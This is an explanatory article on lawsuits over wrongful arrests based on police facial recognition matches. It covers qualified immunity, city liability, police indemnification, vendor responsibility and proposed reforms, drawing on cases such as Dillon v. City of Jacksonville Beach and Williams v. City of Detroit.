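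Many of the cases go wrong when police ask a witness to confirm the software's match, as they usually do. An officer puts the software's candidate in a photo lineup with five people chosen because they look like him. The software picked him because he looks like the culprit, so he is likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory. If the witness picks him, the identification looks like independent confirmation, even though the software's mistake largely produced it. According to Dillon's complaint, more than half of the 15 cases involved tainted lineups. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) addresses this problem in support of Porcha Woodruff, who sued a Detroit detective after a false match and a lineup led to her arrest.

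A judge's signature on a warrant also helps the officer defend against a lawsuit, unless the officer misled the judge. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) and later cases, a warrant can be invalid if the officer knowingly or recklessly left out facts that would have defeated probable cause. The victim therefore has to prove more than carelessness, the standard in a negligence case.

According to Dillon's complaint, the judge who signed the warrant read of a "93% match on facial features", but Scott O'Connell, the Jacksonville Beach officer who investigated Dillon, left out three pieces of evidence. A restaurant manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. Dillon had also told O'Connell on the phone that he had a scar running from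 his hairline to his nose.

Whether or not it deters police, Dillon's lawsuit has produced information that he could hardly have got otherwise. In late November 2026 his lawyers asked to amend the complaint again and add three defendants. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports their allegation that an analyst at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the suspect's picture through several other face recognition programs three days after the match, "with negative results". They also allege that nobody told Jacksonville Beach. The city opposes the request, and the court had not ruled by December 2.

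### Qualified immunity and a new technology

Even if an officer violated the Constitution, qualified immunity protects him from damages unless the law was clearly established at the time. Courts usually look for an earlier ruling on similar facts. Cushing, in *qualified immunity*, a series of posts on the news site Techdirt, quotes Judge Don Willett's complaint: "Plaintiffs must produce precedent even as fewer courts are producing precedent." Courts may dismiss a case because the law was unclear without deciding whether the officer violated the Constitution, which leaves the next victim without a precedent too.

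New technology makes this problem worse, because an officer can say that no court had yet ruled on a face match like his. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, made a similar argument when Alain Vizcay Osorio sued him. Police had arrested Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith refused Kilmer immunity at that stage and let the case go ahead. He held that police may not arrest people on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech reports. He also saw good reason to believe a judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio.

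The result depends heavily on how a court describes the right. Police have long known that they can't arrest somebody on an unverified tip, and a face match is arguably another tip. If a court instead requires an earlier case about face recognition, the officer will often win. Meredith's approach seems better, since evidence must be reliable even when it comes from a new source. But his ruling doesn't bind other courts. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win immunity once the evidence is in, as the Michigan officials did in *Cahoo*.

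Qualified immunity ends fewer cases than its reputation suggests. In *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), the law professor Joanna Schwartz examined 1,183 civil rights suits against police and other law enforcement defendants in five federal districts. The defendants could have raised the defence in 979 of them, and courts dismissed 38 of those (3.9 percent) because of it. That figure leaves out people who never sued because a lawyer expected to lose on immunity, and it doesn't include the cost of litigating the defence. A lawyer might well turn down a case in which a face match led to a single night in custody, because the damages may be too small to justify years of argument.

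### When a city has to pay

Unlike a private employer, a city isn't automatically liable under Section 1983 for what its staff do wrong. Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the victim has had to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Failure to train officers can count, but only if it shows "deliberate indifference" to people's rights. But cities can't claim qualified immunity.

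The Supreme Court has made failure to train hard to prove. New Orleans prosecutors hid a laboratory report in John Thompson's case, and he spent 14 years on death row before his lawyers discovered it. A jury awarded him $14 million. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Court overturned the award because he had not shown a pattern of similar violations from which the office would have known its staff needed training.

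A written rule about face matches can help a city in court, even if its officers ignore it. Jacksonville Beach's rule, in place since April 2022, calls the results "strictly investigative leads". The city can argue that O'Connell broke its policy and that it should not pay for conduct it had forbidden. Dillon's lawyers answer that the rule required officers to make their own identification but did not explain how, so an officer could think a lineup was enough. It did not cover poor pictures, lineups built around a match or what to tell a judge. To show that the city knew of the danger, the lawyers list wrongful arrests in Detroit, New Jersey, Maryland and elsewhere. That is persuasive as common sense, but after *Connick* a court may require a pattern in Jacksonville Beach itself, which would leave the first person harmed in each city with the weakest case against it.

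Angela Lipps may have an easier case against Fargo, North Dakota. US Marshals arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 over bank frauds committed more than 1,200 miles away. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), her suit alleges that Fargo's police had no policy, training or oversight for face recognition, and a court could find that the need for some training was obvious. The comparison suggests that cities have an incentive to adopt a cautious rule, which strengthens their defence, without spending anything to make officers follow it.

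Jason Killinger's case against police in Reno, Nevada, raises the same issue with a private system. The Peppermill casino's software matched him to someone else, and police arrested him. The ACLU and the Innocence Project are supporting his lawsuit, according to Burt (2026) in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*. In October, Burt (2026) reported in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's liability depends on how it trained its officers. A city that owns no face recognition software may see no reason to train its officers in it, but they still have to decide what to do when a security guard shows them a match.

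Some of Kentucky's model rules are also written to keep internal policy out of court. A state law, reprinted by FindLaw, required a working group to publish a model policy by January 2024, and the version from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet tells officers to corroborate a match with other evidence. A template from the Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2023) states at the start that it "does not enlarge an employee's civil liability in any way". This disclaimer can't change what the Constitution requires, but breaking a department's own rule is not in itself a constitutional violation. Somebody arrested because an officer ignored the template may therefore have no claim under Section 1983 for that alone.

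### Who the victims sued

Four of the cases show how widely time in custody and money can differ:

| Person | Time in custody | Defendants | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | 30 hours | Detroit, its police chief and a detective | $300,000 and new police rules in 2024 |
| Randal Reid | 6 days | A Louisiana sheriff and a detective | $200,000 in 2025 |
| Angela Lipps | More than 5 months | Fargo and a detective | Seeks $10 million |
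| Robert Dillon | Overnight | Jacksonville Beach, a sheriff and two officers | Undecided |

Williams's settlement came to $10,000 for each hour in custody and Reid's to about $1,400, before lawyers' fees. Settlements depend on the harm, the strength of the evidence and how much each side wants to avoid a trial, so they give a police force only a rough idea of what a wrongful arrest will cost.

None of these four people sued the company that made the software, and Osorio sued only the detective. NEC, Rank One and DataWorks Plus are not defendants in *Williams v. City of Detroit* (2024), although news reports had named all three. Product liability rarely covers lost liberty or wages, and a company is liable under Section 1983 only if a court treats it as a state actor. A plaintiff who wins a civil rights case can also recover lawyers' fees from the other side, which is unusual in an ordinary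 American tort case. That makes suing the police more attractive than suing the vendor, even if both were at fault.

Vendors also warn their customers. According to the ACLU of Ohio, Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, warns with its results that they are not a reliable identification. The warning helps the victim against the police, since an officer who read it can't claim that the software identified anyone. But it also makes a claim against the vendor harder. A lawyer could argue that both were at fault, but the simplest story for a jury is that the police ignored a clear warning.

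A false match isn't always a malfunction, since the software is supposed to return lookalikes. Lipps's case may not have involved a false match at all. Fargo's police chief said that West Fargo officers had searched with the photograph on a fake identity card used by a suspect, and that his own detectives had wrongly assumed the search included surveillance pictures. If the card carried a real picture of Lipps, the match was correct, and the detectives' mistake was to think that the picture showed the person at the bank.

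It can also be hard to tell whose software was responsible. The first version of *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), filed in June, named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs Florida's shared face database. The July version dropped him and referred only to a search of "an FRT [facial recognition technology] database". A person who sues before knowing which program produced the match has good reason to start with the officers, whose names are on the warrant.

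### Who pays for the police

Officers almost never pay. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), Schwartz collected records from 44 large law enforcement agencies covering 2006 to 2011. People suing over civil rights violations recovered more than $730 million in about 9,200 cases. Officers contributed in 0.41 percent of those cases and paid 0.02 percent of the money. Together they paid well under $200,000 over six years, less than Detroit paid Williams alone. Governments paid the rest, including in cases where they had disciplined or fired the officer. In 37 smaller forces Schwartz also studied, no officer paid anything.

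A lawsuit can still worry an officer, since it takes years and can affect a career. But O'Connell's career did not obviously suffer from the arrest itself. Jacksonville Beach promoted him to corporal on December 3, 2024, less than six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon. A police force that wants careful investigations can use promotions and assignments, which are much stronger tools than damages and don't require waiting for a court.

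The cost may not reach the police department either. In *How Governments Pay* (2016), Schwartz found that many cities pay damages from general funds, and that some cities that charge their police budgets add money to them when payouts exceed the forecast. Smaller cities often buy insurance. Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, but the law professor John Rappaport has documented insurers raising premiums and insisting on better training. Fargo's mayor said in March 2026 that the city had contacted its insurer about Lipps, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*.

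Suppose that checking a face match properly costs $200 in staff time, and that without the check, one match in 100 leads to a wrongful arrest that does $100,000 of harm. The check prevents $1,000 of harm on average, so it is worth making. But if victims recover only a tenth of their losses overall, because most never sue or lose on immunity, skipping the check adds only $100 to the city's expected bill. The check saves the city money only if the city expects to pay for more than a fifth of the harm. If the money comes from a general fund, the police department has no financial reason to make the check, however much victims recover.

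This assumes that police managers know about the suits and respond to the figures. In earlier research, Schwartz found that few of the forces she studied systematically gathered information from the suits against them. A chief who doesn't know which mistakes led to payments can't correct them, however large the payments are.

### What changed in Detroit, Fargo and Florida

Detroit's settlement with Williams is the best candidate for a lawsuit that changed what police do. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports that it bars police from arresting anyone based solely on a face match, or on a photo lineup generated from one. Police must also review cases from 2017 to 2023 that used face recognition, and tell a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence. The lineup rule is the important one because it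 addresses the mistake that led to most of the known arrests.

These rules came from the terms of the agreement rather than the $300,000 payment. Detroit spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on its police and could have paid that sum without changing anything. The order of events also suggests that the cost of litigation was not enough. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police had held for three days after a false match in 2019, sued the city in 2020, and Williams sued in 2021. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match and lineup. The police chief announced new rules that August, when her case became national news and Williams's suit was still pending. The settlement followed ten months later.

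Liability contributed to the new rules, because Williams's lawyers could offer to settle in exchange for them only because the city faced a trial. But a city that cared only about money could often settle for cash alone, and most victims have reason to accept. Williams's lawyers came from the ACLU and a university clinic, and they wanted to change police practice. A victim who has rent to pay, and whose lawyer gets a share of the damages, may care more about the money.

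Courts can order police to change their rules without a settlement, but the person suing has to show a real risk of being harmed again. The Supreme Court applied that requirement in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), in which a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop sought an order restricting chokeholds. Dillon wants a court to order changes as well as award damages, according to the ACLU of Florida. He alleges in his complaint that his photographs are still in the database and included in every search. He also alleges that a sheriff's deputy had identified him as a suspect through face recognition in another case, an altercation at a bar in April 2023. These allegations give him a better argument than most people in his position, though a court may still think another wrongful arrest too unlikely.

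Fargo changed its rules before anybody sued. In March 2026 its police chief issued a temporary order that banned the use of face recognition results from other police departments and promised training for investigators. Lipps did not sue until September. The city commissioners had privately discussed a possible suit with their lawyer the week before the order, so the threat of having to pay may have influenced it. But reporters were also asking questions, and the chief had just discovered that his earlier defence of the investigation was wrong, so embarrassment would explain the order equally well.

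Cases from the Jacksonville area show that a written rule can do little to prevent arrests based on false matches. The sheriff there, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer brought him a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". His office still had Jalil Richardson arrested in North Carolina over a car theft after a false match and a lineup, so the sheriff's stated standard was not controlling what his officers did. Richardson was held for nearly three months before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. According to Dillon's complaint, Jacksonville Beach did not investigate its mistake, retrain its officers or revise its rule after the charges against Dillon were dropped. Florence also had a rule that a match was only a lead, according to Osorio's complaint. Richardson was arrested before Dillon sued in June 2026, so his arrest is not evidence that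 Dillon's lawsuit failed to deter police.

Evidence from a few cities can't establish whether liability reduces wrongful arrests in general. The complaint's list has no Detroit case after February 2023, as one would expect if the new rules worked. But some arrests on the list took more than three years to become public, so later ones in Detroit could still emerge. The list also doesn't show how many searches each force ran, and a force that made one wrongful arrest in 10,000 searches may be more careful than one that made none in 50. To compare Detroit with cities that had not paid, researchers would need police to publish their searches, the arrests that followed and the cases they later dropped.

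### Making cities liable without immunity

One proposal is to make the city pay whenever its officer violates somebody's rights, as a private employer would. New Mexico adopted a version in 2021. Its Civil Rights Act lets people sue a public body under the state constitution, rules out qualified immunity and caps damages at $2 million. Colorado's 2020 police reform kept suits against officers but also ruled out qualified immunity for claims under its new law. An officer who did not act in good faith can owe up to $25,000 or 5 percent of the judgment, whichever is less.

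New Mexico's approach works better for cases involving face matches. Under it, whether the officer's mistake was also the city's policy no longer matters, so the city can't protect itself with a cautious rule that nobody follows. It also puts the cost on the organisation that controls training, software and promotion. In the $200 check example, it could raise the share of the harm that the city pays for above one fifth. The legislature would still need to charge the damages to the police budget and not top that budget up afterwards.

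Neither law compensates people whom police arrested with probable cause. A legislature could make cities pay for every wrongful arrest that began with a face match, however careful the officers were. As with false accusations of fraud, the rule should cover mistakes by people as well as software. Otherwise, police might rely more on eyewitnesses, who also pick the wrong person.

It would also need a test for who was wrongly arrested. Prosecutors drop charges for many reasons, including frightened witnesses, so paying everyone whose charges are dropped would compensate some guilty people. This rule might also tempt a city to avoid paying by pressing for a guilty plea to a minor offence. Requiring proof that the police had the wrong person would avoid much of this. Osorio could show that he was not at the bank, and Lipps had bank records from Tennessee. But an innocent person who was home alone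 at the time of the crime might have no such proof.

### A share for the vendor

A vendor can change how its results look, even though it can't make a detective check an alibi. The Jacksonville match reached O'Connell in an email. According to the newest filing, a patrol officer had pasted "Similarity: 93%" into it without including any warning. The picture used for the search was a photograph of a computer screen, with the suspect's face partly in shadow. A program could reject a picture that poor, or return a rank instead of a percentage that officers are likely to misread. It could also print the warning and the number of other candidates on every result, so that both are still there when someone forwards it.

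These changes would cost little and help every customer at once. At least 196 agencies had access to Florida's shared database in 2022. It would be reasonable to make a vendor pay a share of the damages if it left out a safeguard that would probably have prevented the arrest. This claim resembles the one about the cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County, where the best criticism was of the screen, not the detector. Even an excellent program will return lookalikes, so a vendor should not have to pay just because its program returned one.

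The victim should still be able to collect everything from the city. Lipps was in a Tennessee jail and could not have been expected to work out which police force had run the search and which company's software it had used.

### Bans and rules about warrants

Other proposals try to prevent the arrest instead of making someone pay for it. At least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned police use of face recognition, according to Dillon's complaint. A ban doesn't depend on victims finding lawyers or on cities responding to costs. But it gives up the leads that helped to solve crimes, and it doesn't compensate anyone.

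A city's ban has to cover searches run by others as well as those run by its own police. Fargo's detectives relied on West Fargo's search, and in Reno the match came from a casino. A city that forbids its police to buy the software but lets them act on matches from outside would prevent few of the arrests described here. It may even make them harder to prevent, because its officers will know less about how the search was done.

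Narrower rules let police run the search but restrict what they can do with the result. Indiana, like Detroit, bars arrests based only on a face match and a photo lineup. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) proposes that police get a specific warrant for face recognition.

However, a judge can only weigh what the police provide. A judge had already approved Dillon's arrest, based on an application that described the match misleadingly and left out the evidence against it. Adding a second warrant would probably do less than requiring police to attach the picture they searched with, the full list of candidates, the results of any other searches and any evidence that points to someone else. This requirement would also help victims who later sue, because an officer who left out a required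 item would find it hard to claim he didn't know it mattered.

Courts can enforce such rules by excluding evidence. In a Cleveland murder case, police got a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home without telling the judge that they had relied on face recognition. The trial judge excluded what they found, and prosecutors appealed. Losing a murder case may worry a detective more than a payment from the city treasury. But excluding evidence only helps people against whom the police found some, and nobody found any against Dillon or Lipps.

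The restrictions therefore need to be backed by damages. Jacksonville Beach already told its officers in writing that a match was only a lead, but nobody faced consequences for breaking that rule until Dillon sued. A statute could set out the checks police must make before an arrest. If they skipped one, the city would owe the person arrested a fixed sum for each day in custody, with no immunity. That person would not need to prove a city policy, only that the check was missing, which the warrant file should show. People with larger losses could still sue for the rest.
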